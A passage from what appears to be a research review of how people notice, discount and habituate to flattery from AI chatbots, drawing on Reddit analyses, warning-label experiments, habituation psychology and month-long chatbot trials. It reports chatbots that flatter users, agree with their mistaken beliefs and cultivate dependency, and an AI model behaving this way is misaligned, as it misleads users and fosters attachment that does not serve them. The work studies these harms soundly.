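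Bo and colleagues also tested whether AI use predicted who noticed sycophancy, and found no significant relationship. But only seven students noticed it and 17 didn't, so the test had little chance of finding one. For a student with a perfect score on the machine-learning quiz, the 95% interval for the effect of heavy AI use ranges from making noticing almost impossible to raising its odds more than a hundredfold.

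Another result suggests that experience may make users less influenced by sycophancy. The students rated their confidence in 12 statements about each program, on a scale from −100 to 100, before and after using the chatbot. Among those who used AI less, the sycophantic chatbot left beliefs about 22 points less accurate than the other chatbot did. Among heavier users, the difference was only about 4 points. Perhaps heavier users have protective habits, such as checking advice, even when they do not recognise sycophancy. But the estimated interaction between AI use and chatbot type is only about twice its standard error, and it did not appear when the researchers counted correct beliefs without weighting them by confidence. Their statistical model also had no separate term for AI use, so if heavier users ended up with more accurate beliefs whichever chatbot they had, part of that advantage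 would appear in the model as resistance to sycophancy.

People recognise sycophancy much more easily in other people's conversations than in their own. In the second of the three studies behind the Social Sycophancy Scale, Rehani and colleagues had 291 people each read one conversation, in which the chatbot either agreed with and flattered the user or challenged the user's view. On the five-point scale, readers gave the sycophantic chatbots an average of 4.09 and the others 2.70. The gap was 2.32 standard deviations, a measure comparable to d'. If every reader called a chatbot sycophantic when its score passed the midpoint between those averages, the hit rate (H) would be about 0.88 and the false-alarm rate (F) about 0.12. On the three items for obsequiousness, which include excessive flattery, the gap was 1.85. A repeat with new readers and new conversations produced a smaller but still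 large overall gap of 1.57.

The contrast with Bo's students has several possible causes. The readers had no stake in the conversation and no program to repair, whereas one student reported being too absorbed in the task to see any difference. The readers also answered specific questions about flattery and agreement, while the students had to think of sycophancy themselves. The less sycophantic chatbots in the readers' study openly challenged the user, which made the difference clearer. Finally, Bo and colleagues varied only agreement with mistaken beliefs and deliberately left out praise. The students might have noticed gushing compliments more easily than agreement with a wrong idea.

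Direct questions seem to help people describe their own conversations. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* used participants' perceptions and automated analysis of the responses to confirm that its sycophantic and neutral chatbots behaved as intended. To notice flattery, however, a user must both perceive that a chatbot is supportive and judge that the support is undeserved.

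Flattery is hard to recognize without a frank response for comparison, and everyday use seldom provides one. Naveed and Fain measured how a model's feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems changed when the user added that they really liked the piece. Excluding ties, the default version's feedback became more positive in 94.7% of cases, compared with 90.4% for a version instructed to be highly sycophantic and 65.2% for one told to put accuracy first. Someone who has used only the default version for a year may have read a lot of inflated feedback, yet have little idea what the model would have written if they hadn't said they liked the work.

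### What long use might teach

Some users make their own comparisons. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed discussions on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with about 11 million members. The researchers searched for 73 keywords and collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments, written by some 54,000 users in the second half of 2025.

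Many posters recognised sycophancy from stock phrases, especially openings such as "Perfect" or "Beautiful". Others tested for it. One entrepreneur gave ChatGPT business ideas they knew were weak, and it supported all of them. Some users pretended to be someone else, put the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or asked the same question in a different tone to see whether the answer changed. Several compared successive versions of ChatGPT, and one dated the change in its behaviour to a particular month.

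Most of these methods give users a comparison that they lack in ordinary use. A user who submits a plan they know to be bad also knows that any praise for it is undeserved. If the assistant praises good and bad plans alike, users can't learn anything about a plan's quality from its praise. Only comparing versions clearly requires long use, though. A newcomer could submit a bad business plan on their first day if they thought of doing so.

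One poster had learned to skip compliments, and described their eyes jumping straight to where the content starts. This person must still recognise flattery at some level to skip it, but might report very little of it in a survey. If they later rated a response, the compliment might not affect the rating, or it might still add to a general sense that the assistant was pleasant.

These posts show what some users can do, but they provide little evidence about habitual users in general. Noshin and colleagues note that people on Reddit tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than the wider public. The keyword search narrows the sample further, because people who have never noticed flattery have no reason to write about it. The posts therefore can't be used to estimate how often users notice flattery. They also don't establish how long their writers had used AI, or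 whether they discovered sycophancy through use. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update a few months earlier had widely publicized the problem. One user gained confidence in a project from ChatGPT's praise and lost it only when other people began to describe the praise as a deliberate design choice.

Better evidence that exposure can train perception comes from a related skill, recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid freelancers to judge whether a person or an AI model had written each article. In the first round, five people who often used AI for writing or editing identified 92.7% of the AI-written articles and mistook about 3% of the human-written ones for AI-written. Four people who never used AI, or used it only for other purposes, identified 56.7% and mistook about 52%. These averages imply a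 d' of about 3.3 for the frequent users and about 0.1 for the others. Across all five rounds, the frequent users' majority vote misclassified only one of 300 articles. The researchers gave them no training or feedback.

The comparison exaggerates how much frequent use helps a typical person, because the researchers were looking for the upper limit of human ability. One of the five frequent users had stood out in a pilot. To find more, they recruited ten people who often used AI and had experience editing its output, gave them a short test, and kept only the four who then classified at least 54 of 60 articles correctly. One of the four low scorers in the comparison used AI every day, though not for writing, so what people do with AI may matter more than how often they use it. Readers in general seem to perform like the low scorers. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants rated whether news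 texts were likely to have come from a person or an AI, and their ratings for texts from six AI models differed from those for human texts by only 0.04 standard deviations.

Part of this skill could carry over to flattery. When the frequent users explained their decisions, they most often mentioned vocabulary, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by sentence structure. Habitual users could learn to recognise the assistant's usual compliments in the same way, and the posters on r/ChatGPT seem to have done so.

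Judging whether praise is deserved is a different problem from recognizing AI writing. A reader can find signs of AI writing in the text itself, but the sentence "Your poem is wonderfully evocative" may be flattery in one conversation and fair comment in another. To tell which, the user has to know how good the poem is. Experience with chatbots does not teach that, and people who ask for feedback often do so because they are unsure. Chatbot users also seldom find out whether a compliment was accurate, whereas an editor who works on AI-written drafts usually knows where they came from and so can connect the style with the source. Finally, most people would rather believe that they have written a good poem, while the readers who tried to recognize AI writing had no personal reason to prefer either answer.

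Experienced users can miss AI writing when its usual signs change. One of the five frequent users identified between 87% and 100% of the AI-written articles in the first three rounds. When Russell and colleagues switched to a newer model, o1-pro, this reader caught only 5 of 30, and caught none when they told the model to avoid the usual signs of AI writing. The reader had treated contractions and slang as evidence of a human author, and the newer model used both. The other four users did much better. Similarly, if a company trained its assistant to drop the opening compliments but not the inflated assessments, users who had learned to watch for "Great question!" might conclude that the flattery had stopped.

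People may also not realise when their skill is poor. The low scorers were close to guessing and the frequent users were nearly always right, yet their average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.03 and 4.39 respectively. So a habitual user's confidence that they can spot flattery is weak evidence that they can.

### Whether noticing protects people

Even if experience makes flattery easier to notice, ratings will change only if people mark down the flattery they notice. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a warning helps in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. They had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict in a live chat like the one Cheng and colleagues ran, except that everyone talked to the affirming chatbot. The groups differed only in the banner above the chat. One group saw no banner, a second was told only that the chatbot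 was AI and not human, a third was warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth saw this warning plus a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Telling people that the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and perceived objectivity by 0.11. They also made people slightly less willing to use it again, and the longer warning reduced ratings of response quality by 0.14. Neither warning made people feel less understood, validated or cared for, and neither significantly changed how far people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

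Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warnings affect people's considered opinion of a chatbot, while sycophancy may work by making people feel understood. They also mention the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. This effect would fit the finding that Rehani's readers recognised sycophancy towards a stranger, whereas Bo's students blamed their own prompts.

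The evidence for a gap between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title implies. The explicit warnings reduced people's belief that they were in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither reduction is significant, but both are close to the significant reduction of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. As with the experienced and inexperienced computer users, one significant and one non-significant result do not establish a difference. The researchers had decided in advance that a benefit of at least 0.15 would be meaningful, and that they would accept a null result only if the confidence interval excluded a benefit that large. For belief in being right, the intervals for the two explicit warnings extend to reductions of 0.19 and 0.20. Only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair the relationship meets the standard for a null result. The experiment does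 rule out large benefits, since the intervals exclude any much above 0.2.

People who have been warned that a chatbot might flatter them still have to notice whether it is doing so. Nobody in the experiment talked to a frank chatbot, so we cannot tell whether the warning made people better at distinguishing flattery from frankness or just more suspicious of chatbots in general. If it only made them more suspicious, they would also have trusted a frank chatbot less.

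A simple model connects noticing to the flattery premium. Suppose flattery makes a response more pleasant and so adds g points to its rating, and a rater takes off k points whenever they think a response is flattering. The flattering response then gains g − kH on average. The frank response loses kF, because the rater sometimes suspects it wrongly. The premium is the difference:

premium = g − k(H − F).

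With g = 0.5 and k = 0.3, Carla's premium is 0.45 and Ana's is 0.38. Someone who identified every case of flattery with no false alarms would still have a premium of 0.20. Better discrimination can make the premium negative only if the penalty k is larger than the pleasure g. If k is zero, better discrimination has no effect on the premium.

The evidence on k, the penalty people impose on flattery they recognise, is mixed. Rehani's readers trusted a chatbot less when they saw more obsequiousness in it (correlations of −0.26 and −0.34 in two studies). This suggests a penalty, although people who already dislike a chatbot may also be readier to call its praise excessive. People in Fogg and Nass's experiment seem to have imposed little or no penalty, even though they knew the computer's praise was empty. On r/ChatGPT, a rough count of emotional words found positive feelings about sycophancy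 or related behaviour in about 10% of the discussions and negative feelings in about 9.5%. Some users, including people who were isolated or in distress, valued the validation and defended it. For them, k may even be negative, meaning that recognising flattery raises their rating.

In the warning experiment, the longer warning lowered ratings of quality by 0.14 standard deviations, which gives a rough idea of the size of the penalty. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, people rated the affirming chatbot about 0.33 standard deviations higher than the blaming one. If the figures are comparable, people who had read the warning would still rate the affirming chatbot about 0.19 higher, even if the warning didn't change their ratings of the blaming one.

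A rater can therefore be good at identifying flattery and still reward it. A test that asked raters only to pick out flattering responses, for example to screen them before they supply preference data, would measure H and F but not k. A rater could get a perfect score, comment that a response was too flattering, and then choose it over the frank one. In an ordinary paired comparison, the reward model would be trained on the choice without the comment.

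## How responses to repeated praise fade

People who recognise flattery may still enjoy it, but perhaps less with each repetition. In the earlier model of the premium, g is how much the pleasure of flattery adds to a rating. It could be 0.5 points for a user's first compliment and 0.1 for the hundredth, even if the user never gets better at noticing flattery. Psychologists have described this kind of decline, called habituation, since the 1880s, mostly in responses to simple stimuli such as sounds and lights. They have studied praise much less, and much of that work involves children.

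### What habituation is

According to the review *Habituation to pain*, Thompson and Spencer made the first list of habituation's typical features in 1966, and Rankin and colleagues updated their definition in 2009. In *Habituation of reinforcer effectiveness*, Lloyd, Medina and colleagues (2014) argue that the same features apply to rewards, including smiles and praise.

If an assistant opens every response with "Great question!" and the user's pleasure habituates, that pleasure will fall with each repetition until it levels off. It will fall faster if the compliments come close together. After a few days without the assistant, it will recover at least partly, but after several such breaks it will fall more quickly once the praise resumes. Intense stimuli keep their effect longer than weak ones, so warm praise for the user's courage may please for longer than "Great question!" The decline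 is also partly specific to the stimulus, so a differently worded compliment may still please. An unrelated event, such as sudden criticism, can revive the response to the original phrase. Psychologists call this dishabituation, and it also weakens with repetition.

Lloyd and colleagues expect everyday social rewards to lose their effect quickly, because weak sensory rewards do so in the laboratory. Animals that could switch on a light did so less and less during a session, whereas food kept its effect for longer. But a compliment may matter more to a person than a light does to a laboratory animal, so these results are weak evidence of how quickly responses to praise fade.

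The decline is usually a negative exponential, according to a Florida State University summary of the classic features. If R_1 is the response to the first compliment, R_end the level at which the response settles and k the speed of the decline, the response to the nth compliment is

R_n = R_end + (R_1 − R_end) exp(−k(n − 1)).

With R_1 = 10, R_end = 2 and k = 0.1, the second compliment gives 9.2 units of pleasure, the eleventh 4.9 and the fiftieth 2.1. The pleasure above the final level of 2 units halves about every seven compliments.

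The value of k for AI flattery is unknown, and it affects what we can learn by comparing frequent and infrequent users. For example, two people might each use an assistant for a year, one weekly and the other daily, and read one compliment per session.

| Compliments read | Pleasure if fading is fast (k = 0.1) | Pleasure if fading is slow (k = 0.002) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (first session) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
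| 11 | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 52 (weekly user after a year) | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| 365 (daily user after a year) | 2.0 | 5.9 |

If fading is fast, the two users respond alike because both lost most of their pleasure in praise months ago. The chatbot studies that found no difference by frequency of use therefore cannot rule out a steep decline in the first weeks, since their samples seem to have included few newcomers. The calculation leaves out recovery between sessions, which would restore more pleasure for the weekly user than for the other.

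Responses can also grow with repetition, a process known as sensitisation. Groves and Thompson (1970), in *Habituation*, proposed that habituation and sensitisation develop independently in the nervous system and that their sum determines the observed response. Their theory fitted experiments on a leg reflex in cats with severed spinal cords and on the startle response of rats. For example, if habituation lowers a response by 3 units over five repetitions and sensitisation raises it by 4, the response grows by 1 even though habituation has begun.

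Repeated compliments might please a user less (habituation) while irritating them more (sensitisation). On the curve above, habituation can reduce pleasure to zero but cannot turn it into dislike. If habitual users came to rate flattering responses below frank ones, habituation alone could not explain it. Flattery might be irritating them more, or they might have learned to spot it and rate it down.

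### Other reasons why praise loses its effect

Fatigue is the simplest alternative. A user at the end of a long session may respond less to everything, including jokes and good advice.

Satiation is a temporary drop in a need after a person has met it, as when someone who has just eaten turns down a meal. Approval may work in a similar way. In the experiments of *Satiated with belongingness* (2008), people who had just experienced social acceptance did relatively poorly on tests of self-control if they believed the tests measured socially attractive traits. An offer of cash removed the deficit, so they could still do well but had less reason to seek acceptance.

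People may also learn that praise from a particular source carries no information, whether or not it still sounds pleasant.

A researcher could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time after praise has lost its effect.

| Explanation | After a break | With new wording | From a new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Recovers | Little change | Little change |
| Habituation to a phrase | Recovers, at least partly | Recovers | May recover |
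| Satiation for approval | Recovers if others give little approval meanwhile | Little change | Little change |
| Learning that a source praises everything | Little change | Little change | Recovers |

The entry for habituation and a new source is uncertain because habituation sometimes depends on where it took place. *Context-Specific Habituation* (Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti, 2021) reviews evidence that a response can fade in one context and persist in another. A familiar compliment might therefore regain its effect when it comes from a different chatbot, or even from the same one in a redesigned app.

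### Experiments on satiation for approval

In 1958, Gewirtz and Baer tested whether approval influences children more after they have gone without company. St. Cloud State University's *Behavioral Principles* describes three groups of children. One group spent a period without social contact, another had plenty of it, and the third had neither treatment. All the children then dropped marbles into one of two holes, and the experimenter expressed approval of some of their choices. Approval influenced the deprived children most and those who had had plenty of contact least.

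In *Differential satiation for a social reinforcing stimulus* (Landau and Gewirtz, 1967), a woman said "yafeh", Hebrew for "well done", to five-and-a-half-year-old boys 4, 12, 30 or 60 times during a ten-minute session. The boys then made 75 attempts at a two-choice task, and she said "yafeh" after every correct one. The more often they had heard the word beforehand, the less it helped them learn. Boys who had heard it 4 or 12 times learned the task, while those who had heard it 30 or 60 times showed no reliable learning.

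The effect clearly depended on the dose, but the highest dose was one "well done" every ten seconds. Someone using an AI assistant might read a compliment every few minutes, and habituation is slower when repetitions are further apart. The woman also praised the boys on a timer, so they could learn little from her praise about how well they were doing. They could have become bored with the phrase, had enough approval, or learned that her praise meant nothing.

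Eisenberger's 1970 review also found that people who had received praise before a task generally improved less when an experimenter later praised them. Lloyd and colleagues argue that the designs of these studies do not show whether satiation or habituation caused the smaller improvement.

Later experiments suggest that repeated praise loses its effect because recipients learn about the person who gives it. In *Person specificity of the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* (1972), 40 third-grade children heard an adult say "good" either 2 or 16 times in ten minutes. They then took a learning test in which either the same adult or a stranger praised correct answers. The difference between children who had heard "good" twice and those who had heard it 16 times was much smaller with the stranger. If the children who heard it 16 times had simply had enough approval, or enough of the word "good",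 they should have responded weakly to both adults.

*Effects of informational input on the "social deprivation-satiation effect"* (1973) tested the role of information more directly. Before the session, the experimenters told some of 74 third-graders that the adult usually said "good" many times, and others that the adult said it only a few. The adult then said it 2 or 20 times. As predicted, the description alone affected how well praise later worked, and it also changed the effect of the praise the children actually heard.

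In the third experiment in this line, reported in *Effects of social satiation on efficacy of social and nonsocial reinforcers*, Babad and Weisz (1976) gave 40 second-graders either 2 or 20 compliments, then rewarded correct answers with the same word of praise or with a plastic token. Frequent praise weakened both rewards, even though the children had received no tokens before. This contradicted earlier studies, in which social satiation had no effect on other rewards. In *The Effect of Brief Social Deprivation on Social and Nonsocial Reinforcement* (1963), for example, which studied 49 first-grade boys, prior social contact mattered only for boys who then received social rewards. Babad and Weisz attribute the conflict to the source of the reward, which was a machine in the earlier studies and the adult who had given all the praise in theirs.

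The explanation is plausible, but it is based on comparing different studies rather than on testing a person and a machine side by side. An AI assistant doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it praises automatically but converses like a person. Users who treat it as a person may discount everything it offers, including sound advice, once they decide that it praises everyone.

These experiments also measured whether praise helped children learn, not whether they enjoyed it. People might stop learning from praise but still enjoy it, so experience could make flattery less persuasive without lowering the ratings people give it.

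### Gaining and losing someone's esteem

The order in which people hear praise and criticism may matter too. In a 1965 experiment by Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder, 80 female students each had a series of short conversations with another woman and overheard her opinion of them after each one. The woman, who worked with the researchers, was always positive, always negative, or changed from one to the other partway through. The students then rated how much they liked her on a scale from −10 to 10.

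| Opinions the student overheard | Average liking |
|---|---|
| Negative, then positive | 7.67 |
| Always positive | 6.42 |
| Always negative | 2.52 |
| Positive, then negative | 0.87 |

Students liked the woman more when she criticized them at first and praised them later than when she praised them throughout, although they heard more praise in the second case. Students whom she praised first and criticized later liked her least, but their ratings did not differ significantly from those of students who heard only criticism. Later attempts to reproduce these effects had mixed results.

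Habituation could explain part of this pattern, since the effect of constant praise has more time to fade. But early criticism may also have made the later praise more credible, or the praise may have relieved some anxiety. Lower expectations of praise would produce a similar pattern. Whatever the cause, an assistant that was frank for a month and then praised a poem might please its user more than one that had praised every poem.

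### Measuring attention to repeated warnings

Ratings of pleasure cannot measure whether a user has stopped looking at the compliments. Computer security researchers have measured attention to repeated messages more directly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped steeply when people saw a security warning for the second time, then declined by smaller amounts, roughly following the exponential curve.

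*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) followed 15 people over five days. Each day they lay in a brain scanner and saw 40 warnings four times each, mixed with other images. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the others changed appearance, for example by turning red or jiggling. The researchers also showed new images every day to separate habituation from tiredness.

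Brain activity in response to the warnings fell, and so did the average number of fixations, or places on the screen where the eyes pause, from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, each repetition reduced the number by about 0.25, or roughly 0.76 over three repetitions. People regained about 0.37 overnight, about half of that loss. Attention fell more slowly for warnings that changed their appearance, but it did not recover more overnight.

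Vance and colleagues then tested whether people also acted on warnings less often. For three weeks, 102 students downloaded phone apps from a store the researchers had built. The students saw about five permission warnings each weekday, and the researchers told them to reject any app that asked to do certain risky things, such as delete their photos. The share of risky apps rejected fell from 87% to 55% among students who always saw the same warning design, and from 87% to 76% among those who saw changing designs.

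Some students may have ignored the warnings because nothing bad had happened when they installed a risky app, rather than because they had stopped noticing the warnings. But students in both groups could have learned this, so it does not easily explain why changing the design helped. A break of a day or more also roughly doubled the odds of rejecting a risky app, but this result was significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test.

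Comparing flattery to warnings has limits, since people read warnings to avoid harm and may read compliments for pleasure. But the comparison suggests why a user might not report flattery that always appears in the same place. If every response opens with "Great question!", the user's eyes may pass over it, as one poster on r/ChatGPT described. Eye tracking could test this and costs less than brain scanning, and the two methods gave similar results in Vance's experiment.

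### Habitual posters and likes

In psychology, a habit is a learned action that a familiar cue sets off automatically, and people may keep doing it after its rewards have stopped influencing them. Vance and colleagues distinguish it from habituation, which weakens a response to a stimulus and need not involve any action. Opening a chatbot every morning could be a habit, while caring less about its compliments would be habituation.

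Anderson and Wood (2023), in *Social Motivations' Limited Influence on Habitual Behavior*, studied whether likes encourage habitual social media users to post again. They first reanalysed 1.4 million Instagram posts by 1,836 people. Likes were associated with quicker posting mainly among infrequent posters. This evidence was only suggestive because the researchers used posting frequency to predict the time between posts, and the two measures overlap. They also could not tell whether the likes arrived before the next post.

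Anderson and Wood followed 121 Facebook users for a week, checking their posts about every 15 minutes during the day. They used a questionnaire to measure how automatically each person posted. Among people with weak habits, those whose last post had received about eight more positive reactions waited roughly 29% less time before posting again. Among people with strong habits, reactions made no significant difference. When Anderson and Wood measured habit by past posting frequency instead, the effect of reactions still differed between the two groups, but the effect among infrequent posters just missed significance. The effect of comments differed by self-reported habit but not by posting frequency.

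Strongly habitual posters did not report caring less about reactions. When habit was measured by questionnaire, they reported caring slightly more, and they expected positive feedback to make them post more often. They may have been wrong about their own behaviour, or feedback may have mattered to them in ways posting speed does not capture. A longer wait between posts also gives reactions more time to arrive, which could hide some of their effect on posting speed. The study therefore does not show that the pleasure of receiving a like fades.

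In 2007, Facebook began to display friends' posts more prominently and added a prompt for users to describe what they were doing. In data on 5,319 users, people who had posted about once a week then posted about 10% sooner, while daily posters waited about 43% longer. Anderson and Wood think the new layout disrupted the cues behind the daily posters' habit. These users later returned to their old pace. Anderson and Wood (2021) had reported a similar disruption among frequent users after a redesign in 2008.

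Some laboratory experiments with people failed to show that habits resist changes in reward, although this effect is well established in animals. Anderson and Wood suggest that participants in a laboratory focus on their current goals, and that habits take over more easily amid the distractions of daily life. *Beyond Active and Passive Social Media Use*, a dissertation that tracked 400 Twitter users for two weeks, supports their view, since very frequent posters kept posting regardless of social rewards. But Sero and Lindström (2026), in *Habit, Reward, and Social Learning In Online Posting Behaviour*, found that habit, likes and other people's posts all helped explain 3.3 million Bluesky posts by 500 users. Habit probably reduces the influence of rewards without removing it.

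### Predictions for AI flattery

The effect of stock phrases should fade faster than that of specific praise. "Great question!" never changes, but a comment on the last line of a poem varies with the poem, much as the warnings that stayed effective longer varied in design. Specific praise also carries more information, so a test would need to compare a fixed phrase, empty compliments in varied wording, and praise for particular features of the work. If the effect of varied but empty compliments lasts as long as that of specific ones, novelty explains the difference. If it fades as fast as that of the fixed phrase, users are probably responding to the information.

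A break from praise should restore some of users' reaction to it, though the next decline may be faster. A new model should also restore some of it, perhaps because its compliments use different words or because users don't yet know how freely it gives them. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the model's replies identical and telling half the participants that a new model had written them. The experiment in which a stranger praised the children suggests that the new label alone might restore some of the reaction, at least until users learned that the new model praised everything as well.

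People may use an assistant just as much after its praise becomes less pleasurable, whether out of habit or because it writes good code. Solomon (1980) argued that social attachment follows the same laws as addiction. In his theory, repeating an experience weakens its pleasure and strengthens the discomfort of going without it, so a user could come to miss praise more even while enjoying it less.

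Developers can't infer from steady use that people still enjoy flattery, since use may have become a habit. Clicking the thumbs-up button could also become a habit, so a steady rate of those ratings would be ambiguous too. Trials that follow chatbot users for weeks can record ratings, reported pleasure and frequency of use separately to show whether they decline together.

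## Trials that followed chatbot users for weeks

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 adults in the UK to talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. After each 5- to 10-minute conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot had been. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. The researchers could then follow pleasure and attachment separately in the same people over about twenty sessions.

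The chatbots differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking model jokes, expresses emotions, mentions experiences it has supposedly had and shows interest in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal. All the chatbots ran on the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, which represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers found a pattern in these numbers, called a steering vector, that makes responses more relationship-seeking when added and less so when subtracted. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and randomly assigned each participant to one of these doses. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that responses seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose increased, while the text stayed coherent.

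Written instructions can produce similar styles, but users can override those instructions. In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different style halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

Relationship-seeking is much broader than flattery. A chatbot can ask about someone's day or describe an invented childhood without praising anyone. But the two go together. The model scored 36.9% on a test of sycophancy at a dose of −1.5 and 88.6% at 1.5, though both doses were slightly outside the range that participants encountered. The trial can't separate the effects of praise or agreement from those of jokes and personal talk.

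Many participants had used AI before, and a third had used it for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. The trial is therefore evidence about how people get used to one chatbot, not how they respond to AI for the first time.

### The appeal of a warm chatbot over twenty sessions

Averaged over the month, people rated the relationship-seeking models (doses of 0.5 and 1) 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the relationship-avoiding ones. Ratings peaked at a dose of 0.5, so people liked extra warmth only up to a point. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released by companies between 2023 and 2025, and estimated that the median 2025 model corresponds to a dose of about 0.28.

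In the first session, the relationship-seeking models had an advantage of 11 points in engagingness. By the twentieth, it had shrunk to 4. Ratings of these models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. There are 19 steps between the first session and the twentieth, so the total change is

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) = 6.84 points,

which reduces the advantage from 11 to about 4.2. The warm models' decline accounts for 3.2 points of this and the reserved models' gain for 3.6. Slightly more than half of the change, about 53%, came from people warming to the reserved models.

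If both trends continued in a straight line, the advantage would disappear after about 12 more sessions. But responses to a repeated stimulus usually level off, so some of the advantage might last.

A change in expectations could explain both why ratings of the warm models fell and why ratings of the reserved models rose, because each participant used only one model. Habituation to warmth can explain only the fall. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a warm response contains 8 units of praise and a reserved one contains 3. Newcomers who expect 5 would rate them +3 and −2. If each group comes to expect what it receives, both ratings move to 0 and the gap between the groups disappears. Yet anyone who compared the two responses side by side would still rate the warm one 5 points higher. Since nobody in the trial compared the models after a month, we can't conclude from the shrinking gap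 that people's preference for warmth had weakened.

People found the two kinds of model about equally helpful (a difference of 0.2 points), and this gap did not change significantly over the month, so a chatbot can apparently become less appealing without people finding it less useful.

The topic of conversation also affected ratings. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss their emotions and personal lives, and the other half to debate UK policy. Participants initially rated emotional conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this rating fell by 0.22 points per session relative to the political conversations, which would make emotional conversations about 1.6 points less engaging by the twentieth session. Their helpfulness ratings fell even faster. Some of the fading appeal in everyday use may therefore come from repeating the same kind of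 conversation, whatever the chatbot's style.

Dropout is unlikely to explain these trends. Of the people who had at least one conversation, 91% stayed until the final session, and this share did not differ between models. Being paid £12 an hour probably kept some people in the trial who would otherwise have abandoned a dull chatbot. This makes the ratings easier to interpret, but it also means the trial can't show who would have quit without pay.

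### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure that an experience gives, from wanting, the motivation to seek it again. The two usually go together, but someone may keep checking a phone that no longer entertains them. Kirk and colleagues measured liking by ratings of engagingness and likeability. They measured wanting by separation distress, or how much participants agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

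Separation distress was 6.0 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. Distress rose by 1.92 points a week on average, and by an extra 0.61 points a week for each unit of dose. The average relationship-seeking dose was 1.5 units higher than the average relationship-avoiding dose, so the gap in distress between the two kinds of model grew by about 0.9 points a week. Most of the rise occurred regardless of the chatbot's style.

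Distress also rose mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. They may have been sad to lose a daily routine, or even a source of income. Either would raise distress in every group, but neither explains why it rose faster with warmer models.

In a second experiment, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. One session with a relationship-seeking model did not significantly change how likely they thought they were to seek AI companionship in future, whereas a month of sessions raised this self-rated likelihood by 5.8 points. The researchers also told participants that the servers would be shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, which took time and earned them nothing extra. After a month of sessions, 44% accepted, and the odds of accepting were twice as high as after a single session.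 But the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two experiments, so these comparisons between one session and a month are less reliable than comparisons between doses.

Average liking could fall and average wanting could rise because of changes in different people. Kirk and colleagues therefore estimated each participant's trends in liking and wanting, then sorted participants into four groups.

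| | Wanted the AI more | Wanted the AI less |
|---|---|---|
| Liked the AI more | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liked the AI less | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers regard the 23.0% of participants who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. This figure covers all the models, including the reserved ones. Overall, 41.1% of participants liked the AI less over time and 68.2% wanted it more. If liking and wanting had changed independently, about 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would have been in both groups. The actual figure is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The main classification uses only the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking barely fell counts the same as one whose liking fell sharply.

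Warmth made the split more common. The researchers estimated one additional case for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of about 4 percentage points. The estimate rose to one for every 11 people when they compared emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model to political conversations with a relationship-avoiding one.

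For some users, then, ratings may fall while attachment grows. The trial found no sign that this attachment helped them. Relationship-seeking models improved people's mood slightly more during conversations, but this benefit shrank over the month, and users' emotional and social health at the end was no better.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot

The fourth study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* comes closer to testing flattery. Its 1,364 participants talked to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions on tone and conversational style, and differed only in how they treated the user's views. The sycophantic one agreed and gave support, the neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the user's reasoning.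 The study therefore tests the effect of active agreement, which need not include praise.

Participants completed 12 sessions of 7 to 20 turns each over three weeks. They chose from 16 topics that involved a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these topics because uncritical support could do harm. That risk also makes the styles easier to tell apart than they would be in a recipe request.

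Throughout the three weeks, people felt more understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the other two. They also found it more helpful, felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. People came to feel slightly more understood over time by both the sycophantic and the neutral chatbot, with a steeper rise for the sycophantic one. Other session measures, such as mood and certainty, stayed flat or fell slightly.

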